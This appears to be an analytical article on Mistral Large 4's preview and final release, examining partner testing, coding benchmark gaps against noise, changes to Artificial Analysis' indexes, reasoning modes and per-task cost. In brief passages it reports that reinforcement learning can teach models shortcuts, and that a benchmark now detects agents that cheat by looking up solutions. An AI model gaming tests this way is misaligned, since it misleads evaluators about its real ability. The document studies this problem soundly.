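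This differs from fixing a memory-safety bug in a C project because a running application has logins, settings and connections to other services, and an attacker's way in may be a careless configuration that appears nowhere in the source code. Reported weaknesses are also easier to check. An agent can prove it found a way in, for instance by retrieving a record it should not have been able to read, so false alarms need not take up much time. A customer learns about missed weaknesses only if human testers examine the same application or an attacker finds them first.

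Stanciuc gives no names, numbers of flaws or comparisons with human testers. It is also unclear whether these customers had the ordinary API or the less moderated version. If they had the ordinary one, that would slightly support Mistral's claim that the model doesn't refuse legitimate security work.

### Which changes came from feedback

Mistral wrote at the release that it had used feedback from the preview. The clearest example is the choice of reasoning modes, which Stanciuc traces to requests from early testers. Mistral describes these testers only as governments and enterprises. The new low mode replaces one called "None", so preview users seem to have had to choose between no reasoning and a great deal of it, and they may well have asked for something in between.

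It's less certain that testers were responsible for the more efficient high mode, although Stanciuc credits them with that too. LeMagIT and Artificial Analysis had both pointed out that the preview was expensive to run, so Mistral had good reason to cut token use even if none of its partners complained.

The link between customer feedback and the gains in coding and security is even weaker. Stanciuc writes that this feedback guided the extra reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since complaints can show a developer which training tasks to build. But Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, mentions three weeks of training and customer testing together without connecting them, and Franzen reported on 6 October that Mistral already planned to continue reinforcement learning during the preview and tune the final checkpoint. Most of the improvement would probably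 have happened anyway, with feedback affecting where some of the effort went.

Mistral also had limited time to act on feedback. If a partner reported a problem after ten days, Mistral had less than two weeks to understand it, write suitable tasks and checks, and train the model on them. That might be enough to fix a common annoyance, but probably not a deep weakness.

### What three weeks of testing can establish

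Training continued during testing, so most of the testing was of an earlier version than the one released. Three weeks of training from 6 October would have ended around 27 October, two days before the release. Unless Mistral gave its partners intermediate versions, they spent nearly all their time on the preview and had at most a couple of days with the final model, which is long enough to run a benchmark but not to try the model in a security team's daily work.

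The preview's strengths probably carried over, because further training on coding and security is unlikely to make a model much worse at either. But the final model may have new weaknesses, because reinforcement learning can teach a model new shortcuts or make it more willing to help with attacks. Testers of the preview could not have caught problems that arose later.

Three weeks is enough to notice frequent problems, such as a model that thinks for too long, refuses routine requests or doesn't work with a company's tools. Rare failures are another matter. If each task has a probability *p* of ending in a serious failure, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

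$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who runs 1,000 tasks without a serious failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that gives the model 100,000 tasks a month would see about 300 serious failures. This estimate also holds only if later tasks resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely for misuse because attackers look for requests that work.

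Other questions need more time, no matter how many tasks testers use. Nobody can tell in three weeks whether the model's code will be easy to maintain a year later.

Public testers also could not check how easily someone could retrain the model to drop its safeguards, because that requires the weights. The less moderated version was a partial substitute. If state authorities measured how much that version helps an attacker, they have evidence about what a modified copy of Large 4 could do, which would be among the most useful results of the testing.

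### Unfavourable results, governments and the release date

None of the named partners appears to have published a negative result. This is weak evidence that they had none, because Mistral chose which statements to print. The few endorsements it printed also don't show how many companies tried the model.

The unfavourable findings came from people Mistral had not chosen as partners. Downing reported within three days that the preview trailed several Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' main index, although it did better on a security test. The day after the release, LeMagIT wrote that Artificial Analysis' revised tests showed gaps in the model's programming ability but supported Mistral's claims about security. Artificial Analysis' results, whether favourable or not, deserve more weight than the partners' praise because it also tests Mistral's rivals.

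No government body appears to have published an evaluation of Large 4, and Mistral does not seem to have named the state authorities involved. Agencies often keep such work confidential, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested the model. The only request Stanciuc attributes to governments and enterprises is for more control over thinking time, which is what a prospective buyer would ask for. Mistral sells to the public sector, so some of the "government testing" may have been closer to a product trial than a safety review.

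Mistral also seems not to have said which findings would have delayed the release. In its preview announcement, it promised the weights by the end of the month without stating any conditions. It could have committed, for example, to withholding the weights if the less moderated version broke into a well-defended network without human help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testers could have stopped the release or only improved the product. The weights came out two days after the date Franzen had reported, but no public information links the delay to a tester's finding.

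## Coding results before and after

Mistral has given scores for both versions of Large 4 on only one individual coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model rose from 28% to 41%. For the final model it adds a result on FrontierCode 2.0, a score on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, and a study in which people compared the model's code with that of its rivals. Mistral's charts give these scores on the two individual tests, with dashes for models that it left out of a chart:

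| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, final | 41% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 28% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | – | 14.2% |
| Muse Spark Open | 6% | – |
| Beam 1.0 | 3% | 2.9% |

Large 4 leads the two American models, Muse Spark Open and Beam, by more than any reasonable margin of error. Mistral's claim to lead all open models is much weaker, because it depends on a gap of 1 point over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 points over DeepSeek on FrontierCode.

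### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announces a competing test, quotes one of the tasks that agents must do in the terminal. The agent must rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to run at least 5,000 times faster. A hidden checker compares the new version with the original on many awkward cases. The instructions state all of this, so the test mostly measures whether a model can solve a hard problem that someone else has carefully defined.

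Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of 66 tasks, and the score is the share of attempts that pass the task's tests. The preview's 28.3% corresponds to 56 successes in 198 attempts, the final model's 41% to 81 or 82, and GLM-5.3's 40% to 79 or 80. The final model had about 25 more successes than the preview, but only one to three more than GLM-5.3. Mistral describes this as "taking the lead", but Nolan's description of it as a tie is better.

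The Terminal-Bench tasks are public, so any developer can write similar training tasks, and solutions can end up in training data by accident. There's no sign that Mistral trained on the test itself, and training on similar tasks is a legitimate way to improve a model. Still, a gain on Terminal-Bench can overstate the gain on a company's own terminal work.

Public coding leaderboards have been unreliable. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked solutions and a list of requirements that the tests assume but the instructions omit. Errors from leaked solutions and unstated requirements add to the statistical noise described below, and no formula accounts for them.

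### Which gaps exceed noise

Luck affects scores even on a flawless test. A second run gives a slightly different result, and a different set of 66 tasks would suit some models better than others. For a test with *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error of a score *p* is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If it is 1, a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so repeating the task adds no information. If it is 0, each extra attempt adds as much information as a new task.

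The real correlation is somewhere in between. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that, on another set of coding tests, models were two to three times as likely to pass at least one of three attempts as to pass all three. For a model that scores around 40%, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, assuming its chance of success follows a beta distribution across tasks. With that correlation, the standard error of Large 4's 41% on Terminal-Bench is 4.9 points.

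The standard error of a gap between models A and B is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

and a gap has to exceed about 1.96 times this to rule out chance with 95% confidence. This is the margin for asking which model would do better on fresh tasks of the same kind. It's somewhat too strict, because both models faced the same tasks and share some of their luck in the selection.

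A less demanding question is whether rerunning the same tasks would produce the same ranking. The selection of tasks then no longer adds error, so the squared standard error of each score shrinks to $p(1-p)(1-\rho)/(nk)$. The table gives both margins in percentage points. The FrontierCode margins assume three attempts at each of 132 tasks, which is how Artificial Analysis runs that test.

| Final model compared with | Gap | Margin, same tasks again | Margin, fresh tasks |
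|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, Terminal-Bench | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3, Terminal-Bench | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminal-Bench | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FrontierCode | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3, FrontierCode | 1.9 | 4 | 8 |

The improvement since the preview is almost twice what random variation between reruns could explain, and about equal to the stricter margin. That margin is too wide for this comparison because two versions of one model probably fail many of the same tasks. If their results on the tasks correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to about 9 points. In that case the gain is very likely real, but its true size could be anywhere from 4 to 22 points.

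Large 4 is probably better than DeepSeek at terminal work, though the 10-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It is clearly better than Kimi K3. Neither test shows a clear difference between Large 4 and GLM-5.3. Confirming a true one-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take more than 12,000 tasks.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test something closer to ordinary programming. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. A model is asked to change one of their projects and has to write code that the maintainer would merge. It has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and a neighbouring part of the program has the same bug, a thorough model fixes both.

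A change that fails any of a task's blocking criteria scores zero, and other changes are scored on a weighted list of criteria. In Artificial Analysis' version of the test, a change that passes the blocking criteria earns between 70% and 100%, according to the Chinese edition of its methodology, *Coding Agent Index 方法论*. If Cognition's scores work the same way, Large 4's 19.7% means that it passed the blocking criteria on between 20% and 28% of its attempts.

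The FrontierCode 2.0 result is better evidence than the Terminal-Bench result in two respects. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so Mistral could not have trained on them. Cognition also published the test on 27 October, about when the three weeks of extra training must have ended, so Mistral had almost no time to optimize for it. But the preview has no FrontierCode 2.0 score, so the result is evidence of the final model's ability, not of how much the model improved.

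Large 4's lead over DeepSeek is too small to be meaningful. Kimi K3 scores 17.3% in Mistral's chart but 17.7% according to Cognition, and that 0.4-point difference is as large as Large 4's lead.

It is also unclear which DeepSeek model Mistral beat on FrontierCode. Mistral's Terminal-Bench chart names "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017", apparently the October update, but its FrontierCode chart leaves out the suffix. So does Cognition's table, which gives the same DeepSeek score of 19.3%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran FrontierCode 2.0 in its own agent software, Stirrup, the 1017 version scored 28%. That is about 9 points higher, and luck explains a difference of only about 4 points on the same tasks.

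Either the newer DeepSeek is much better or Stirrup produces higher scores. Results for other models favour the first explanation:

| Model | Cognition's run | Artificial Analysis' run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 28% (1017 version) |

Stirrup evidently doesn't raise every model's score, although it may suit DeepSeek. Most likely, Mistral's 19.7% is slightly above the score of a DeepSeek model that was already out of date when Large 4's weights came out, and about 8 points below the current model's. A fair comparison would need a score for Large 4 itself in Stirrup.

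All the open models in Mistral's chart are also far behind the best closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5's score is more than double Large 4's. Two days before Mistral's release, Cognition wrote that its results left a lot of room for improvement in open models and "even more so for western OSS models". Large 4 has since closed the gap between western open models and other open models.

### Why the index did not rise

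The final model scores 48% on the Coding Agent Index, which averages three tests. Mistral describes this as "effectively tied with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3", with 47% fewer tokens per task. Nolan reports that, according to Mistral, the model narrowly beats all other open models, while Artificial Analysis reportedly ranks it second, one point behind GLM-5.3. The margin for a rerun of the whole index is about 3 points, so "tied" is accurate whichever model is slightly ahead.

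The preview's 49.8% is harder to explain, given the 13-point gain on one of the three tests. Mistral gave the preview's results on each part:

- **DeepSWE v1.1: 61.7%.** The data company Datacurve built DeepSWE to test whether an agent can fix or extend software from a brief request. It has 113 problems in five languages, taken from private code so that models are less likely to have seen them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.
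- **SWE-Atlas-QnA: 59.4%.** Here the agent answers questions about a program instead of changing it. Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA* describes 124 tasks on 11 open-source projects, with reference answers by experts. A typical question asks how the parts of a system interact, or why something in it looks broken.
- **Terminal-Bench 4.0: 28.3%.**

These average exactly 49.8:

$$\frac{61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3}{3} = 49.8$$

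That matches the version 1.5 formula in *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German edition of Artificial Analysis' methodology. If the final model's 48% comes from the same formula, its three scores must add up to 144. Terminal-Bench accounts for 41 of that, so the other two add up to 103 and average 51.5, whereas the preview averaged about 60.6 on them. Allowing for rounding, the fall would be between 8 and 10 points. On unchanged tasks, luck explains less than 4 points, so either the model got substantially worse at two kinds of coding work or the measurement changed.

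A real decline is possible. Mistral trained the final model to think more briefly, which could make it less accurate on long repairs and on questions that require reading a lot of code. Training concentrated on terminal and security tasks could also have weakened other skills. But a nine-point drop would be a severe side effect of three weeks' training, and it would be hard to square with the final model's results on FrontierCode, which involves the same sort of work as DeepSWE.

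Mistral's statements also suggest that the measurement changed. On 6 October it wrote that 49.8% put the preview ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Qwen3.8 Max. It did not mention GLM-5.3, although the human study in the same post included that model. At the end of the month, Mistral called GLM-5.3 the leading open model on the index, with a score of about 48%. If both figures were on the same scale, the preview would have beaten GLM-5.3 at launch, and Mistral would surely have advertised that. It is more likely that GLM-5.3 scored above 49.8% on the earlier scale, or that Artificial Analysis had not yet tested it in the same way.

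Artificial Analysis changes its Coding Agent Index often. Its Spanish page *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* shows that version 1.3 used an older Terminal-Bench. Version 2.1 averages FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a modified SWE-Atlas-QnA, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Mistral does not say which version its 48% comes from. It can't have been 2.1, because Mistral's chart presents Terminal-Bench 4.0 as part of the index, but it could have been an intermediate version that had already replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode.

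Replacing DeepSWE with FrontierCode would lower almost any model's score, because FrontierCode is much harder. The final model would score roughly 20% to 28% on it, compared with the preview's 61.7% on DeepSWE. To reach an index score of 48%, it would then need between 75% and 83% on the SWE-Atlas questions, up from the preview's 59.4%. Artificial Analysis adjusted the grading of those questions, so an increase that large is conceivable, but it is a lot to attribute to grading.

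The other possible explanation is that the agent software changed while the tasks in the three tests stayed the same. Artificial Analysis tested the preview before publicly launching the software, and changes in between, such as a stricter time limit, could have lowered every model's scores on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA.

A change in the set-up is therefore the more likely explanation, though it is not possible to tell from the published figures which change it was, or whether there was also a smaller, real decline. Mistral could settle this by publishing the final model's two missing scores, preferably with the preview's scores from the same version of the index. Until then, the Coding Agent Index supports only the claim that the final model is about as good as GLM-5.3, and is not evidence that Large 4 improved between 6 and 29 October.

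The puzzle also makes the Terminal-Bench gain less certain, because some of the 13 points may come from any change Artificial Analysis made to its software between the two measurements. But a change that made the other tests harder is unlikely to have made this one easier, so the training probably still accounts for most of the gain.

### Two labels for 28% and a reported 25%

A footnote in Mistral's first announcement attributes the preview's Terminal-Bench score to a private evaluation by Artificial Analysis, but the chart in the second announcement labels the score "selfreported".

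Both can be true. Artificial Analysis appears to have run the test but given the result to Mistral instead of publishing it. Mistral therefore had to supply the preview's figure itself when it charted scores from the public index. The figure is the same in both posts apart from rounding. The preview's three scores also support the October footnote a little, because they all match whole numbers of successes in three attempts per task: 209 of 339 on DeepSWE, 221 of 372 on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 56 of 198 on Terminal-Bench. A test with a different number of tasks or attempts would have been unlikely to produce all three scores.

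The label still matters because Mistral's most quoted improvement, from 28% to 41%, starts from that figure. Stanciuc and Nolan both report the rise using Mistral's numbers. Nobody outside the two companies can look up the 28% on Artificial Analysis' site and check its settings.

There is a larger discrepancy in the final model's scores. Artificial Analysis reportedly gives the final Large 4 only 25% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its Intelligence Index. That is 16 points below the score in Mistral's chart and also below the preview's score. Chance variation on the same 66 tasks explains at most about 7 points of the 16-point gap.

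The agent software is the probable cause. The Coding Agent Index tests combinations of a model and a coding agent, and Artificial Analysis publishes it partly to show how much a model's performance varies between agents. For the Intelligence Index, the company runs at least some of its agent tests in Stirrup. Agents differ in how much output they pass to the model, how long they let it run and how they handle a command that hangs, any of which can determine whether a long task succeeds. Somebody may also have confused two numbers, since the preview's overall score on the revised Intelligence Index was 25 as well. But a low score would fit the programming gaps that LeMagIT reported.

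If the 25% is correct, the choice of agent software affects Large 4's score more than the three weeks of training did. A developer who connects the model to an unusual agent should not count on 41%. For the same reason, Large 4's score on one index can't be usefully compared with a rival's score on the other. The 60.9% that Nolan gives for Mythos 5.1, for instance, is comparable with Large 4's 41% only if both scores come from the same set-up.

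### What human graders preferred

Mistral also had the data-labelling company Surge compare the final model's code with that of four rivals. Graders saw two answers to the same prompt side by side, without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the better one.

| Opponent | Preferred Large 4 | Preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 44% |
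| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 78% |

These are Mistral's clearest wins over Chinese models. Mistral doesn't say how many prompts it used, which makes the smaller win difficult to judge. A 64% preference needs about 50 independent comparisons to differ reliably from an even split, and most studies have more than that. A 56% preference needs about 270. The loss to Claude Opus 5.5 would be convincing with fewer than 20 comparisons.

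Win rates show how often graders prefer a model but not by how much. A model whose code is slightly tidier every time would win 100% of comparisons. People can also judge readability, which automatic tests tend to miss, but they may prefer a clean answer with a subtle bug to an ugly one that works. FrontierCode is a useful comparison for the Surge results because it also rewards code that a maintainer would want. DeepSeek comes closer to Large 4 than GLM-5.3 does on both, while GLM-5.3 comes closer on Terminal-Bench. The graders' preference for Large 4 over GLM-5.3 is compatible with a tie on Terminal-Bench, since the two tests reward different things.

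The preview had its own Surge study, with a different design. Professional annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, again without knowing which model had written it:

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

Nobody can subtract one study from the other, because an average rating and a win rate are different quantities. A rough conversion is possible with an assumption about how much the ratings vary. If individual ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and are independent, the chance that the preview's answer would rate higher than GLM-5.3's is

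$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.74-3.60}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 54\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A standard deviation of half a point would give 58%. Either figure is below the final model's 64%, which hints that the extra training improved the code as people see it, or at least that it didn't make it worse. This counts slightly against the idea that Large 4 lost nine points on ordinary software engineering. The hint is a weak one, because the prompts and graders may have been different.

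Against Anthropic's models, the same conversion gives the preview about 37% and the final model 22%. The opponent changed from Claude Opus 5 to the newer Opus 5.5, so the lower figure isn't a sign of decline. The October study's five models did not include DeepSeek, so there is no earlier result for that comparison. The chart for the final model again omits the suffix 1017 from DeepSeek's name, and graders may have seen the older version.

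Surge ran both studies for Mistral, which decided whether and how to publish them. Maier likewise notes that many of the preview's results came from Mistral alone or from evaluations it had commissioned. Blind grading protects against favouritism by the graders, but not against a sponsor choosing favourable prompts or opponents.

### Coding results since the release

Artificial Analysis remains the main independent source. Maier's overview of 9 November repeats its 48% for the Coding Agent Index and adds no new test runs. By late November, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 2.1 of the index. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now covers 65 models with FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and the regraded SWE-Atlas questions. October scores therefore can't be compared with current ones, even for tests whose names have barely changed.

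In the new version, Artificial Analysis reports how often a model would have passed a task but scored zero because it cheated. On FrontierCode, it uses a scanner and a second model to detect agents that looked up the solution when they weren't allowed to. A low rate for Large 4 would be good evidence that the extra reinforcement learning taught it to program and not to find loopholes.

Mistral's position also depends on what counts as an open model. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model it had measured, open or closed. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so Mistral could leave the model out of its charts two days later. If Moonshot releases the weights and the score holds up in the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 will go from level with the best open model on Terminal-Bench to more than 20 points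 behind it.

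## Overall ability, token use and cost

The three extra weeks of training improved Large 4's general ability far less than its work in a terminal. In high reasoning mode, the final model scores 26 on the Intelligence Index and the preview 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page that compares the company's models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32 when Artificial Analysis revised the index on 27 October, the highest score of any models with released weights. Cost changed much more, from $4.21 for an average index task with the preview to $2.06 with the final model.

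### Why the preview's 38 became 25

On 9 October, Downing reported a score of 38 for the preview. The final model scored 26, but this gap doesn't show that the model got worse, because the preview's own score fell to 25 when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. The 38 almost certainly comes from version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 7 September and later replaced with version 5.

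Version 5 dropped three tests, added two and revised or replaced three others. Artificial Analysis now weights the nine tests like this:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that end in finished files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 5% | No |
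| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes a maintainer would merge | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions on knowledge and reasoning | 10% | No |

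The four tests that came through unchanged make up only 35% of the new index, so no simple conversion exists between the two scales.

A drop of 13 points was normal for an open model. Le Fil IA reports that twelve open models lost between 12 and 16 points while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model therefore grew from 12 points to 26. The open models may have lost points because they had learned the old public tests, whether or not their developers intended it, and private tests removed that advantage.

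That can't be the whole explanation. The highest-scoring model in the open group was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its weights weren't out yet. It trailed the closed leaders most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither test is private. The new tests are also hard. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science and most open models less than 10%. That test makes up 15% of the index, so these models miss nearly all of those points.

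### What one point can mean

Artificial Analysis rounds the scores, so the real gain from preview to final model could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. The gain could also be due to chance. If Large 4 solves about 25% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, 20% of FrontierCode and 8% of Terminal-Bench-Science, random variation in those three tests alone gives a margin of error of about one point when comparing two runs of the index.

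The weights show how little a gain in one area can move the total. Terminal-Bench counts for 10%, so the 13-point improvement that Mistral reports there would add

$$0.10 \times 13 = 1.3 \text{ points}$$

and could account for the entire rise, with no net gain on the other eight tests. If both coding tests had improved by 13 points, the index would have risen by more than 3. Either the coding gains are smaller in the agent software that Artificial Analysis uses for this index, as the reported Terminal-Bench score of 25% suggests, or the model got slightly worse at something else.

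One would expect this training to produce a narrow gain. A model can learn to debug programs from failed software tests, but it won't learn many facts that way, and factual and expert questions make up a quarter of the index. The final model also reasons more briefly, which may have offset some of the gain from better coding. Artificial Analysis does not break the comparison down far enough to tell.

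Most of Mistral's recent progress came before the preview. Mistral Medium 3.5, the next best of the company's models on the page, scores 5. The preview scored 20 points higher, and the model gained only one more point in October.

Mistral calls Large 4 one of the world's most capable open models overall, which is defensible but too broad to show where the model ranks. Maier places the final model tenth of 23 in Artificial Analysis' comparison in early November, and notes that Mistral's own model card puts it behind the leading Chinese open models. The preview had tied with Muse Spark Open. The final model scored one point more, which puts it just ahead, but that lead is also within the margin of error.

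### The three reasoning modes

The final model has three settings for how much reasoning it produces before answering. Mistral recommends low for simple tasks, medium for everyday work, and high, the default, for the hardest problems. Low replaces the preview's "None" mode, and medium is new.

Artificial Analysis has tested two of the three:

| Version | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
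|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, high | 26 | $2.06 | 15.0 minutes |
| Final model, medium | 23 | $1.41 | 11.3 minutes |
| Preview | 25 | $4.21 | 24.9 minutes |

Medium mode costs about a third less than high mode and scores three points lower. It costs a third as much as the preview and scores two points lower. For many users, that is probably a better deal than high mode's one-point gain over the preview.

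Large 4's scores vary less between modes than those of closed models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. Users of Large 4 can save some money by choosing a lower mode, but a higher mode doesn't improve the answers much.

Stanciuc writes that Mistral made the high mode 50% more efficient, but doesn't say what the percentage measures. It could mean 50% more work per token, in which case the same work takes a third fewer tokens. That is close to the 30% cut in output tokens that Mistral reports for Terminal-Bench. It could also refer to the cost of an index task, which fell by 51%. Or it could refer to output tokens per solved terminal task, which fell by about 52% because the model used 30% fewer tokens and its success rate rose from 28% to 41%. All three readings describe a real improvement, but the first does not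 imply that answers are half as long.

### How reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning

Mistral confirms the efficiency gain but does not explain how the extra training produced it. Such training can save tokens in two well-understood ways, and Mistral may have used either or both.

The direct way to make the model briefer is to lower the scores of long attempts. If all eight attempts at a task score 1, plain GRPO teaches the model nothing. Subtracting 0.1 from the four longest makes the average 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. These are the same advantages as in a group where half the attempts failed. Tasks that have become too easy to teach the model anything about coding can therefore still teach it to be brief. Magistral's scaling across a larger batch would make these advantages smaller but keep their signs.

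A small penalty should do little harm on difficult tasks. If long thinking raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.54 even after the penalty, so training still rewards long thinking. A large penalty is riskier, because the model may learn to give up early. Magistral's penalty applied only as an answer approached the maximum length, so using it to shorten ordinary answers would require a lower maximum, perhaps a different one for each mode.

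The indirect way needs no penalty at all. A better agent makes fewer wrong edits, runs fewer useless commands and reads fewer error messages. This saves more than it seems to, because at every step the model has to process the whole session so far. If each of *n* steps adds *m* tokens, the model processes

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. A session of 130 steps that add 1,000 tokens each produces only 130,000 tokens of text, but the model processes about 8.5 million. With 30% fewer steps it processes 4.2 million, about half as many.

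Real coding sessions are around this size. The final model uses roughly 8.5 million tokens per task on the Coding Agent Index, 47% fewer than GLM-5.3, which implies about 16 million for GLM-5.3. In the example above, a model would reach 16 million after about 178 steps. Large 4 could therefore use 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 by taking only about a quarter fewer steps, even if both models think for equally long at each step.

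### Where the lower cost comes from

Mistral currently charges $0.70 per million input tokens, $2.10 per million output tokens and $0.07 per million cached input tokens. Cached tokens are text the model already processed in an earlier request. Mistral's servers reuse the saved intermediate results, so the customer pays a tenth of the normal input price.

For agents this discount matters more than any other price. Assume that the model itself writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step of the 130-step session, and that the servers reuse everything they can:

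| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 8.39 million | $0.59 |
| New input | 0.13 million | $0.09 |
| Output | 0.03 million | $0.05 |
| **Total** | **8.54 million** | **$0.73** |

Without caching, the same session would cost about $6, so token counts are a poor guide to price. GLM-5.3 may process almost twice as many tokens as Large 4, but how much more it costs depends on Z.ai's price for cached tokens and its cache hit rate.

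Artificial Analysis counts cached tokens separately when it calculates the cost of an index task. For its general price comparisons it assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token, which gives Large 4 a blended price of

$$0.7 \times 0.07 + 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 2.10 \approx \$0.40$$

per million tokens.

Figures for the preview's cost conflict, so it is unclear how much of the fall in cost came from lower token prices and how much from using fewer tokens. The preview reportedly cost $5.54 per task, at prices of $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output, which would make the fall to $2.06 a 63% drop. But Artificial Analysis listed the preview at $4.21 in November and still does, without explaining the difference.

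The preview's token prices are also uncertain. Franzen found none in Mistral's launch materials. A day later, the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai listed $0.68 for input, $2.09 for output and $0.07 for cached input in *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The first two are exactly half of $1.36 and $4.18, which looks like a half-price introductory offer. If so, the "price cut" at the release mostly made the discount permanent, and early preview users paid almost the same per token as customers do now.

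Calculating what the preview's tokens would cost at today's prices separates the two effects. The calculation here uses the 7:2:1 blend and assumes that the higher price list also charged double for cached tokens.

| Preview's cost per task | Prices behind it (input, output) | Same tokens at today's prices | Saving from fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.54 | $1.36, $4.18 | $2.80 | 26% |
| $4.21 | $1.36, $4.18 | $2.13 | 3% |
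| $5.54 | $0.68, $2.09 | $5.61 | 63% |
| $4.21 | $0.68, $2.09 | $4.26 | 52% |

The first row is the most natural reading of the reported figures. In it, the price cut roughly halved the cost, and the model used about a quarter fewer tokens. If the current figure of $4.21 is used with the old prices unchanged, the price cut explains nearly all of the drop in cost.

Other measurements make a saving of only 3% unlikely. Output tokens fell by 30% on Terminal-Bench. The time per index task, which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing output tokens by output speed, fell by 40%. In November the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* showed a 50% fall, from 39.6 minutes to 20.0. Faster servers could explain some of the time saved, since Mistral may give the final model more hardware than an old preview. But if the final model produced as many tokens as the preview, it would need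 to run far faster to save so much time.

The saving from fewer tokens was probably between a quarter and a half. The fourth row fits the times best, and the first fits Terminal-Bench best. Mistral or Artificial Analysis could settle the question by publishing how many tokens of each type both versions used.

### Cheaper than the preview, dearer than its rivals

Large 4 was still not cheap after its cost halved. According to Nolan, the preview cost over four times as much per task as comparable open models. If those models' costs have not changed, and the ratio holds on the new version of the index, the final model still costs at least 1.5 to 2 times as much as they do. Nolan does not name the models in the cost comparison, but they probably include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was then about level with the preview, and may include Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

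Large 4 compares even less well with closed models. In Artificial Analysis' October results, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 at $0.98. Both score far higher than Large 4 on the index and cost much less per task, even though Large 4's tokens are cheap. Large 4 is still much cheaper than the closed models at their most expensive settings, with Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costing $10.04 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 costing $13.04.

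On these results, a company that only wants the most ability for its money through an API has little reason to choose Large 4. Other reasons to choose it include keeping data in Europe, adapting the model, and using it for security work that closed models refuse. The index covers many kinds of work, and Large 4 may be better value in coding, where it matches GLM-5.3 with about half the tokens.

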